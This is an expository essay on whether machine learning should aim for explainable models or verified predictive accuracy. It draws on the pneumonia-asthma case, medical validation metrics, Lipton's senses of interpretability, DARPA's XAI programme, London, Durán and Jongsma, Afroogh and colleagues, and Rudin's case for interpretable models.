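# Explainability or Verified Accuracy: What Should Machine Learning Aim For?

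## Black-box models, explanations and tests of accuracy

In machine learning, people build predictive models by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. Many of the most accurate models are *black boxes*, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, even when they can inspect every number inside. *Explainability* is the aim of making a model or its outputs understandable to people, by any method. Many researchers, regulators and users think models should be explainable. Critics reply that tested accuracy should be the goal instead, because anyone can check whether predictions come true, but there is no agreed way to measure an explanation.

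*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project in the mid-1990s that had to choose between explainability and accuracy. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, reached an AUC of 0.86 (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team chose logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each input a single weight, although it reached only 0.77.

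The reason was a pattern involving asthma. The project was also testing a method that produces readable if-then rules, and one of those rules put pneumonia patients with asthma at *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used it to decide who could stay at home would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They were worried about other patterns the network might have learned, for example about pregnant women, that no readable rule had revealed. The logistic regression model had the asthma problem too, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

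This is a good argument for readable models, but a readable model can still leave faults unnoticed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that a newer readable model showed the same kind of pattern for chest pain and heart disease. The 1990s team had missed both because the rule-based method happened not to produce rules about them.

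### Training a model and scoring it

A model is a function $f_\theta(x)$ that turns inputs $x$, such as a patient's age, heart rate and asthma status, into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the predictions come close to the known outcomes of past cases. A good score on those same cases is weak evidence that the model will predict new ones well. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives the extreme example of a look-up table that stores every training case, which fits them all perfectly but cannot predict a new one.

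Researchers therefore hold some cases back from training and test the model on them. Caruana and colleagues trained their own later models on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested them on another 4,352. Testing on held-out cases from the same population as the training cases is called *internal validation*. *External validation* uses cases from a different place, period or setting, which is a harder test. Both measure accuracy only for cases like the ones tested, and the asthma pattern would have passed any test on patients who had received the same care.

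Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real external validation. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tried it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Suppose that a woman counts as high risk when the model puts her probability at 10% or more. Then the results are:

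| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Model gives low risk | 20 | 296 |

*Accuracy*, in the narrow sense, is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, which is (414 + 296) / 894, or 0.79. *Sensitivity* is the share of malignant tumours that it classifies as malignant, 414 / 434, or 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of benign tumours that it classifies as benign, 296 / 460, or 0.64. Specificity is low because the threshold is low. A 10% cut-off means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs, on the view that a missed cancer is far worse. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

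AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two sick patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.1. The model ranks three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 0.75. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91.

Since AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, it can miss serious errors. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, yet no woman would reach the 10% threshold. Van Calster and colleagues therefore also want evidence of *calibration*, meaning that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% turn out to have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance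 measures, warn against 15 of them, and add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

"Predictive accuracy" covers many measures, and picking one takes judgement. But each has a formula, and two people who apply it to the same 894 women will get the same number. The critics say explanations have nothing comparable.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two quite different ways to make a model's output understandable. One is to use an *interpretable model*, which people can follow because its designers kept the calculation simple. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, fit one to the grades of pupils in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20:

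$$\text{predicted maths grade} = 10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55)$$

The formula predicts about 12.3 for a pupil with 15 in Portuguese, and anyone can redo the calculation. A three-layer neural network trained on the same task reduces the average squared error on held-out pupils from 16.0 to 8.9. This difference overstates the accuracy lost by using a simple formula, since the network could use all the recorded attributes of each pupil and the formula used only one. Nobody can say what a given weight in the network stands for, because its effect depends on all the others.

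The other way is to keep the black box and explain its output afterwards with a separate method, which is called a *post-hoc explanation*. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known method, LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. The linear model's weights serve as a *feature attribution*, a score for how much each feature contributed to the black box's output for that input.

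Any such account has to leave things out. Gilpin and colleagues note that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs some 10 billion operations to classify one picture. Printing them all would give a complete explanation that no reader could use. Leaving things out raises the question of *faithfulness*, or how correctly an explanation describes what the model computes. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a simple substitute matched a black-box model in every respect, the model would not be a black box. The substitute must therefore be unfaithful somewhere, or else nobody knows how faithful it is. This conclusion seems a little too strong, since an explanation could be right about one thing (that asthma lowered this patient's score, say) without reproducing the whole model, though someone would still have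 to check it. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" and prefer interpretable models, even though these may be less accurate.

### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that "interpretable" refers to several different properties, and that researchers often claimed their models were interpretable without saying which one they meant.

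The strictest sense is *simulatability*: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The grades formula is simulatable. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not, nor is a very deep decision tree, while a compact neural network might be easier to simulate than either. *Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense by itself. Linear models seem to have this property, but Lipton warns that their weights are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model can be proved to reach a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.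 Human beings have none of these properties and explain themselves post hoc.

The common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not is therefore true in some senses of the word and false in others. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose. He also warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce ones that are plausible but misleading. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has disguised discrimination.

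A further ambiguity causes a lot of confusion: an explanation of the model is not an explanation of the world. "Asthma lowers risk" was a correct account of what the rule-based model computed, and false as medicine. The 0.77 in the grades formula describes exactly what the formula does with a Portuguese grade, but it does not follow that extra Portuguese lessons would help anyone with maths. Freiesleben and colleagues call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and complain that research on interpretability runs them together. Physicists had the same problem long before machine learning. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of the formulas that cosmologists use for the density of dark matter halos: everyone can see what each parameter does, and nobody can say why the curve has that shape. (They reserve "explainability" for this link to knowledge of the world, which is a narrower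 use than the general one.)

### What people want explanations for

According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when a test score does not measure something they care about. These concerns vary, and so does the kind of explanation that would help.

*Trust* is the reason people most readily give for wanting interpretable models, and perhaps the weakest. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then, as Lipton points out, sufficient accuracy is enough to justify it and interpretability adds nothing. Trust is a better reason if it means being willing to hand over control, because then it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right.

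The pneumonia team needed to *find faults*, which can include sabotage. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek from the American defence research agency DARPA, describes a tool for detecting classifiers that an attacker has "poisoned" so that they fail when a hidden trigger appears. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of 2020 alone.

Lipton suggests that a person who wants to *contest a decision*, such as the refusal of a loan, needs an explanation that makes claims they can show to be false, and that the decision would have to change if they did. Little of the research he surveyed dealt with this.

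Scientific insight requires an explanation of the phenomenon, not just of the model. Safety involves monitoring a system while it runs. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which deals with physics experiments, lists explanation as essential where people must detect decisions that conflict with safety constraints and intervene.

### How explainability became a demand

Researchers had worked on readable models for decades, but two events of 2016, one of them the launch of a DARPA programme, turned explainability into a field with its own name and funding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing given to would-be contractors that August, lists questions that users should be able to have answered, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". It also includes a chart on which the more accurate types of model are less explainable. The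 chart became part of how people picture the subject, but Gunning labelled its explainability axis "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea and was not based on measurements. The programme did plan to measure explanations by users' ratings, their ability to predict what the system would do, and their performance on a task.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the program's research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Turek's slides, its user studies had 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter.

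The other event was the European Union's adoption of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman told machine learning researchers that the law would in effect let people demand an explanation of an automated decision about them. Lawyers soon disputed this, and according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the GDPR contains no such legally binding right. By then the idea had spread, and Lipton observed in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) that machine learning papers tended to mention the law in passing and cite only Goodman and Flaxman for it.

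### Three ways in which the demand could be misguided

Lipton's 2017 paper also mentions detractors who call the whole demand misguided. "Misguided" can refer to at least three separate criticisms, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The demand for explanations could be impossible to meet. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar thinks that models will get harder to explain as they grow, perhaps intractably so, and that people may have to give up expecting an explanation for every prediction of a very large model. Better explanation methods could refute this claim.

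Explanation could be *unmeasurable*. Gilpin and colleagues found in 2018 that researchers neither standardised explanations nor assessed them systematically, and in 2026 Afroogh and colleagues still see no agreement on what counts as success. This charge is in tension with the previous one, because without some measure of explanation it is hard to show that a method has failed to provide it.

The oldest of the three charges is that explanation is *unnecessary*. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts, the statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that the goal of algorithmic modelling is a function that predicts well, whatever it reveals about how the variables relate, and Vladimir Vapnik, another founder of the field, argued similarly in 2006. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* gives a modern example from particle physics, where physicists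 who have rigorously validated an algorithm that labels collision events can use its labels without being able to interpret each one. Gambhir and colleagues accept that a fast substitute for a known calculation can be opaque, provided that someone has established where it is valid, but they deny that any scientific use can do without understanding altogether. The pneumonia case bears almost only on this charge. The team gave up an accurate model because they could not read it, and so could not tell what faults it might have besides the asthma pattern.

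## The case for verified accuracy instead of explanation

Critics who call explanation unmeasurable usually call it unnecessary too, and tend to make both charges at once. Taken apart, their argument has four premises:

1. A goal is useful only if some test shows whether anyone has come closer to it.
2. Explanation has no such test, because an explanation that satisfies one audience fails with another.
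3. Predictive accuracy has one, since anyone can compare predictions with what happened.
4. Pursuing explanation costs accuracy, because it rules out good models or uses up time and computing power.

The argument concludes that developers should aim for verified accuracy and that nobody should insist on explanations. It needs the premise that requiring explanations has a downside. Without that premise, it shows only that explanation is a poor target to optimise, and a hospital could still ask for explanations as an extra. The argument also needs the premises about tests, because otherwise the downside might be worth accepting.

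Some researchers dispute the premises. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that explanation lacks a well-defined goal until someone says what it means to understand a model, but he concludes that researchers should work out what understanding is rather than give up. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The critics themselves mostly rely on only some of the premises.

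### Explanations for different audiences

George3d6, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works on explainable models for a living, comes closest to defending all four. Under his definition, which is close to DARPA's, a system is explainable if people can find out why it made a prediction, what would have changed it, and how confident they should be in it. He then asks whether human experts meet that standard.

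His example is a physicist who reduces 100 petabytes of data to the conclusion that the Higgs boson exists. If a layman asks why, the physicist can tell a friendly story about a missing particle that fits the theory, but the story answers none of those questions. Understanding the real answer starts with learning quantum mechanics and takes 6 to 20 years.

Now suppose a bank's model uses terabytes of data about a customer called Steve, including his browsing history and videos of his visits to the bank, to calculate that the bank should lend him at most $14,200. A true explanation of that figure would have to cover the more than 300 billion parameters that played a significant part and how they relate to nearly 700 billion others. George3d6 thinks the model is no less explainable than the physicist, since both have an explanation in principle that is useless to the person asking. People accept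 physics anyway because reactors and graphics cards work.

This comparison is accurate for the layman, but it leaves out other physicists. Thousands of them can follow the real answer and could find a mistake in it, while nobody can do that for the loan model. George3d6 partly anticipates this objection, and suggests that many of the problems people use machine learning for, such as finding the best advance price for a new brand of sparkling water, are too boring for anyone to become an expert in. In that case, nobody would spend the years needed to understand the explanation.

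People also differ in which explanations they will accept. Suppose that AI systems designed a vaccine, planned its trial and wrote up the results, and a parent who distrusts vaccines asks why anyone should believe it is safe. George3d6 imagines answering with either a thousand pages of philosophy, statistics and biology, or a fake video in which the parent's dead mother and local priest recommend vaccination. The video is closer to how most people come to trust vaccines, even though the thousand pages seem like a much better explanation. He admits that he has read only two papers on vaccine trials himself, despite a passion for biology. Relatedly, Sarkar worries that explanations of very large models may not stay objective or apolitical.

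The vaccine example is good evidence that an audience's satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation, but much weaker evidence that no measure exists. For example, an explanation's faithfulness to the model does not depend on the audience. Asthma either lowered the score that the model computed or did not, although researchers have found this hard to measure in practice.

### Two protein clusters

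George3d6 supports the premise about the downsides of explanation with a thought experiment. A model uses two protein clusters to detect cancerous cells in microscope images. Cluster A predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.99 and looks perfectly normal to an oncologist. Cluster B has an AUC of 0.989 and looks dark and sinister. Out of 1,000 pairs of one cancerous and one healthy cell, A would rank about ten in the wrong order and B about eleven. The two clusters almost always appear together in cancerous cells. An explanation tool attributes 51% of the model's decision to A and 49% to B, and a human reviewer marks this as wrong because B looks so much worse.

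George3d6 argues that if the developers should not give B more weight, they should not sacrifice unknown amounts of accuracy for explainability in general either. Research time and computing power are limited, so a team that spends them on explanations has less left for improving predictions.

One commenter replied that the model in this story is already explainable, because its developers can show which clusters it uses and that A tracks cancer slightly better than B. Some people, the commenter said, merely find the explanation ugly. This seems right. The conflict in the example is between accuracy and taste, and the example works only because someone had an explanation of the model and could see that the reviewer's objection was bad.

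The point about limited resources still holds after this reply, but it also applies to testing, which takes time and data too. A team that put all its resources into better predictions would have none left to verify them, and George3d6 obviously does not want that. The choice therefore depends on how much a given amount of explanation or testing achieves.

Another commenter suggested that explainability might guard against overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its data that do not hold elsewhere. George3d6 had stipulated that the AUCs come from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of a dataset and test on the rest. That largely rules out chance, but all the images could still come from one laboratory, and A could result from how that laboratory prepares its slides. An oncologist's suspicion of A would then be useful. George3d6 agreed that explainability techniques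 might often help models to generalise.

He calls his article a source of intuitions, not an authoritative refutation. He says that he does not want research on explainable models to stop, but wants the researchers to know about these problems and try to overcome them. Explainability is a selling point of his own product, so he would be glad to be wrong.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

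The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. He argues that people can test accuracy, and that requiring explanations can make systems less accurate, which harms patients. He depends less on the claim that explanations can't be tested, because he has a stronger objection, which is that explanations in medicine often turn out to be false.

London starts from Aristotle, who distinguished people who know what works and why from "empirics", who know from experience only what works. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the causes involved. Doctors rarely understand a treatment that fully. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they are still unsure why it works.

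Plausible theories have done a lot of harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that this was false. Another mistaken theory, about how drugs act, led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and transplants of the patient's own bone marrow. Investigators tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use.

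These were all explanations of the world, but research on explainability is mostly about explanations of models. The history London cites therefore directly supports only testing treatments instead of trusting theories about them, which few people would dispute. To extend the argument to black boxes, he adds that readable models make the same mistake more likely, because people who can see a model's associations are tempted to treat them as causes. One system he mentions links a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission to hospital, but knowing about this link doesn't help a doctor prevent the readmission.

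Doctors learned that aspirin works by testing an intervention: they gave it to people and saw whether the pain stopped. Developers usually evaluate a model by scoring it on old records, which tests only whether it predicts what happened to patients under the care they received.

London's alternative would close much of this gap. He wants regulators to treat a model somewhat like a drug, which they approve for named conditions. Its developers would have to show that it is accurate for a particular use, on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings. They would also have to look for the conditions under which it fails. Then a *prospective* trial, which follows patients from the time the model enters their care, would compare it with standard treatment on clinically important outcomes. After deployment, hospitals would keep auditing it as their practice changed. Regulators would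 discourage unvalidated uses.

This is far more than most people mean by a well-tested model. London's argument doesn't apply to a team whose only evidence is a high AUC on held-out data. But when a team has done this testing, London calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to reject the more accurate system because it is opaque, without evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar argument in the journal *Science* in 2021, when lawmakers were moving towards requiring explanations of black-box decisions. They object to post-hoc explanations, which in their view produce "ersatz understanding", in which users believe they understand the black box when they have seen only an approximation of it. Changing a few pixels in an image can yield a quite different explanation. After a mistake, an approximate account of the decision may mislead investigators.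 And since doctors, patients and regulators need different things, explanations that help them all would be hard to produce.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that put intelligibility ahead of completeness, and sometimes ahead of realism. He thinks this is broadly the right approach to networks nobody can fully understand. Whether he is right probably depends on what a given explanation omits. A radiologist doesn't need to know about most of the billions of operations in an image classifier, but does need to know if it was responding to the wrong part of the scan.

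Babic and colleagues are more careful than George3d6 about how much accuracy would be lost by requiring explanations. If regulators approved only models that a simple substitute can approximate well, they would exclude highly nonlinear ones. That would sacrifice little accuracy where the inputs are a few meaningful entries from a medical record, but might sacrifice a great deal with images or genetic sequences. Babic and colleagues prefer clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They compare such a device to a prescription drug, which many doctors trust because regulators and other experts have examined it, without knowing much about the trials. But they also report that most AI devices had reached the American market through a process that requires makers only to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without any trial, so doctors who trusted those devices as they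 trust drugs were relying on checks that mostly had not happened.

Babic and colleagues make one important exception. If a model predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, fairness requires a procedure that everyone can inspect beforehand. They would therefore use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy.

### Solving the problems behind the demand

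Maya Krishnan, a philosopher, doubts that there is a "black box problem". She argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method has achieved it. As Pedeferri (2021) summarises her view in *Against Interpretability*, it is unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Someone can know what caused an output without knowing whether it is justified. A person who asks a friend why she gave a certain answer, for example, wants her reasons rather than an account of which neurons fired.

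Krishnan also claims that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that there are other ways to achieve them. A bank that worries about discrimination, for instance, can compare its model's decisions and errors across groups of applicants without understanding the model's parameters. When people call the problem one of interpretability, they assume one possible solution and stop looking for others.

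She therefore agrees with George3d6 only in part. She accepts that explanation lacks a clear test, but her argument does not depend on explanation reducing accuracy, and accuracy is only one of the goals it leads to. She also says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) answer the charge of vagueness with a theory of interpretability and an argument that neural networks are explainable. Pedeferri accepts that people should agree on what they mean by "explanation", but still values explainability as one way of checking whether an algorithm is reliable and ethical. This is reasonable for anyone who is not sure that the other checks have caught everything.

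### Trust in a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's output, such as a diagnosis, if she has good evidence that the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people can know by looking that it is raining without having any theory of vision.

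They also argue that transparency could not provide this justification. For example, one algorithm might classify skin cancers and a second might explain the first by relating a mole's size, shape and colour to the diagnosis. The second algorithm produces appealing pictures, but it may describe the first incorrectly because it, too, may be biased or leave out variables that matter. Someone would then have to show that the second algorithm is transparent, which raises the same problem again.

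The regress argument is a sound objection to trusting post-hoc explanations without testing them. But an explanation can be tested by altering the mole's colour in the image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes as the explanation implies. If evidence of reliability is good enough for the algorithm, it should be good enough for the explanation too. The regress also does not arise for an interpretable model, which needs no second algorithm to describe it.

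In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) draw the evidence for reliability from a set of indicators that support different degrees of trust. They are happy to add a measure of how uncertain the system is about its outputs. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they do not rank the indicators. This makes the theory flexible, but it leaves a hospital without a rule for deciding when it has enough evidence.

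Durán and Jongsma think that a reliable result is not enough to act on. A trustworthy diagnosis can justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer, but whether to give chemotherapy also depends on what the patient wants. They also think that doctors, though they need not be programmers, should understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable rather than accept it blindly.

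Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that facts and values are not so easy to separate. If an opaque algorithm recommends chemotherapy, its recommendation may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. The patient might disagree with that judgement but has no way to discover it.

Their other main objection is that reliability does not last. In their example, people in one postal district live near a toxic factory and have a high rate of severe cancer. An algorithm correctly learns to favour the more serious diagnosis when a scan from that district is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm may go on sending people from the district for operations they do not need. Hardly anyone would notice, since it is hard to tell afterwards that a tumour would never have become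 dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial, not the indicators, would reveal the problem.

Durán and Jongsma could add regular trials to their list. But the factory is a hard case for relying on tests alone, because tests take time and patients have unnecessary surgery in the meantime. If the model were readable, a local doctor who knew that the factory had closed could find the weight on the postal district and change it the same day. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sensibly treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it may stop a model from working on new patients, or stop clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

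### Certification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, which is to replace post-hoc explanations for users with certification by experts. The group consists of nearly fifty researchers from universities and from companies including Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Their main reason is that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful to a complex model will overwhelm the people it is for, while one they can follow will misdescribe the model. Their case does not depend on the claim that explanation reduces accuracy.

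Under the proposed scheme, panels of qualified experts in each field would apply standard tests to AI predictions. A certificate would record how a system performed under controlled conditions. Audits would track its accuracy in different settings, and other experts could challenge the results. Ordinary users would rely on certified systems without needing to understand how they work, much as patients take a prescribed drug because they trust the doctor.

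Afroogh and colleagues think the case for verified accuracy is even stronger for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and choose which software tools to use. When several agents work together, nobody has specified in advance which tools they will call or in what order, and the dangers often lie in how the agents interact. An explanation of one model's output would not reveal those dangers. Afroogh and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter and software that enforces rules while the agents run.

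Afroogh and colleagues mainly object to showing users simplified accounts of black-box models, so "verify, don't explain" would overstate their position. They do not criticize interpretable models, and they value research into the internal workings of models for its contribution to safety. Developers need this research to find faults and steer a model away from harmful outputs.

Some of the difficulties they acknowledge are practical. Panels could become bottlenecks, powerful interests could capture them, and people without access to certified experts would lose out. Experts also have biases, and they disagree over matters such as Covid-19.

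A deeper problem is that the proposal defines "verification" as checking predictions against both established knowledge and real-world outcomes, and the two can conflict. The check against established knowledge rejects a correct but surprising prediction and accepts one that repeats a common medical error. Accuracy was attractive because it does not depend on what anyone finds plausible, and only the comparison with outcomes has that advantage. If a panel approves outputs because they look right to its members, the outputs again have to satisfy an audience, although a better-educated one.

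### Are human experts any less opaque?

Many critics think it inconsistent to demand an account of a model's inner workings when patients don't demand one of their doctor's brain. London argues that clinicians routinely go beyond the evidence, because their patients are often older or sicker than the people in clinical trials. It may be unclear what information they used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have made the same decision. The reasons they give may also be rationalisations. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting, when the real cause was which hand they favour. Society deals with this problem by certifying professionals, and Afroogh and colleagues propose treating AI the same way. London adds that a program's reliability is easier to measure and improve step by step than a clinician's judgement.

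This shows that opacity alone should not disqualify a system, but a model and a doctor who pass the same test do not necessarily deserve the same confidence. An examination covers only a sample of what a doctor has to know, and examiners can trust it because they have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform. They have no such experience with a new kind of model, which may do well on the sample for reasons no human candidate would think of. Afroogh and colleagues stress how differently people and current AI systems reach conclusions.

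They also point out that people get corrected. When a scientist makes a mistake, colleagues say so, and the scientist feels uncomfortable. AI systems mostly lack anything like this. They concede that training on human feedback comes close, but people don't always prefer what is true.

People can also be held answerable for their decisions in a way that black boxes cannot. Durán and Jongsma, who do not oppose black boxes, observe that people hold each other responsible by giving and asking for reasons. Even if many of these reasons are rationalisations, they can still be useful because they commit the person who gives them. If a doctor says that she refused an operation because of the patient's age, others can ask whether age is a good reason and whether she treats her next patient of the same age likewise. A post-hoc explanation creates no such commitment, because it comes from a separate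 program and the black box's own parameters determine its output for the next patient. Someone would have to answer for the model, and that person would need some idea of what it is going to do.

### When understanding is the aim

A medical treatment that works is worth having even if nobody understands it, but in science understanding may be the whole point. In a second post, George3d6 asks whether complex models could replace scientific theories. He suspects that the understanding theories provide is partly an illusion. Schrödinger's equation is short enough to print on a T-shirt, but applying it to any real problem takes an enormous calculation that looks a lot like machine learning. He sees some appeal in clever theories and reaches no firm conclusion. He guesses that scientists will use opaque models for valuable problems such as particle physics and protein folding, and keep intuitive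 theories for problems where nobody needs the best answer or could recognise it.

Gambhir and colleagues start from much the same premise, that machine-learned models and traditional physical theories differ only in size, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. On their account, physicists understand a theory when they can tell how it will behave without doing the full calculation. Newton's law of gravity is so simple that a physicist can see from its form that planets can have closed orbits, whatever the strength of gravity, and that the formula will break down as the distance between two bodies approaches zero. With a neural network trained on the same orbits, she would probably have to find out by trial where it fails. This answers much of the worry about Schrödinger's equation. Applying a short theory may take as much computing as running a network, but physicists can learn useful things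 from the theory before they compute anything.

Discovery needs understanding even more. Suppose that a program searches gravitational data for a formula and returns

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

where the first term is Newton's and the second is new. A physicist of Newton's time would have to decide whether the program has a poor sense of what counts as simple, whether to stop trusting it, or whether Newton's theory is incomplete. A good fit to the data would not settle this. The physicist would have to relate the extra term to everything else that is known about gravity.

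AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well and is extremely hard to interpret, which might seem to support George3d6. Gambhir and colleagues reply that its designers built in some biology. AlphaFold uses the fact that parts of a protein that sit close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. They also conjecture that any model with predictive value must have something explainable about it. As stated, this conjecture is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the explanation yet.

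They also show that accuracy can be the wrong thing to maximise in physics, even for someone who cares only about measurement. Particle physicists train classifiers to label jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision, and compete for the highest score. That score is objective, but the labels are only a step towards estimating some physical quantity, and much of the improvement in labelling disappears by the time anyone makes that estimate.

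Results so far partly support both sides. Gambhir and colleagues report that machine learning has greatly improved measurements at particle colliders, and that cosmologists who made explainability a priority have gained new insights into how the universe's structure formed. But they also ask whether explainable AI has itself explained anything new in high-energy physics, and answer "not yet".

Gambhir and colleagues give practical advice that comes close to supplying the test that critics say explanation lacks. Before computing how much each input contributed to a model's output, physicists should decide which results would make them reject the model, investigate further or claim a discovery. Otherwise they will rationalise whatever comes out. Gambhir and colleagues also suggest that if no possible result would change what physicists do next, they should ask whether they needed the explanation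 at all.

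## The case for interpretable models, and what they cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distrusts post-hoc explanations as much as the critics of explainability do, but she wants to replace black-box models, not keep and test them as Durán and Jongsma would. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she argues that developers should use interpretable models for decisions such as who gets bail or medical treatment, and that they can often do so without losing accuracy. If she is right, the critics' premise that explainability reduces accuracy is false for many of the problems that worry people most.

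### Why Rudin would stop explaining black boxes

Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin thinks a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a defendant who receives it can't tell whether his own case is in the other 10%.

Matching the outputs isn't enough either. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record correlate with race, so a substitute can reproduce many of the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. "You are high risk because you are black" might then fit the predictions while misdescribing the calculation. (This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, only that the substitute was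 poor evidence about how it works.)

Rudin also objects to how complex COMPAS is. It takes more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. Secrecy causes part of the trouble, and Rudin says COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

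Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, meaning only that it isn't inevitable. She says that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, and the data has been properly prepared, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models were just as accurate, and one won a prize.

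Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading their models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, then retraining. Comparing two models on one fixed dataset would not measure this benefit.

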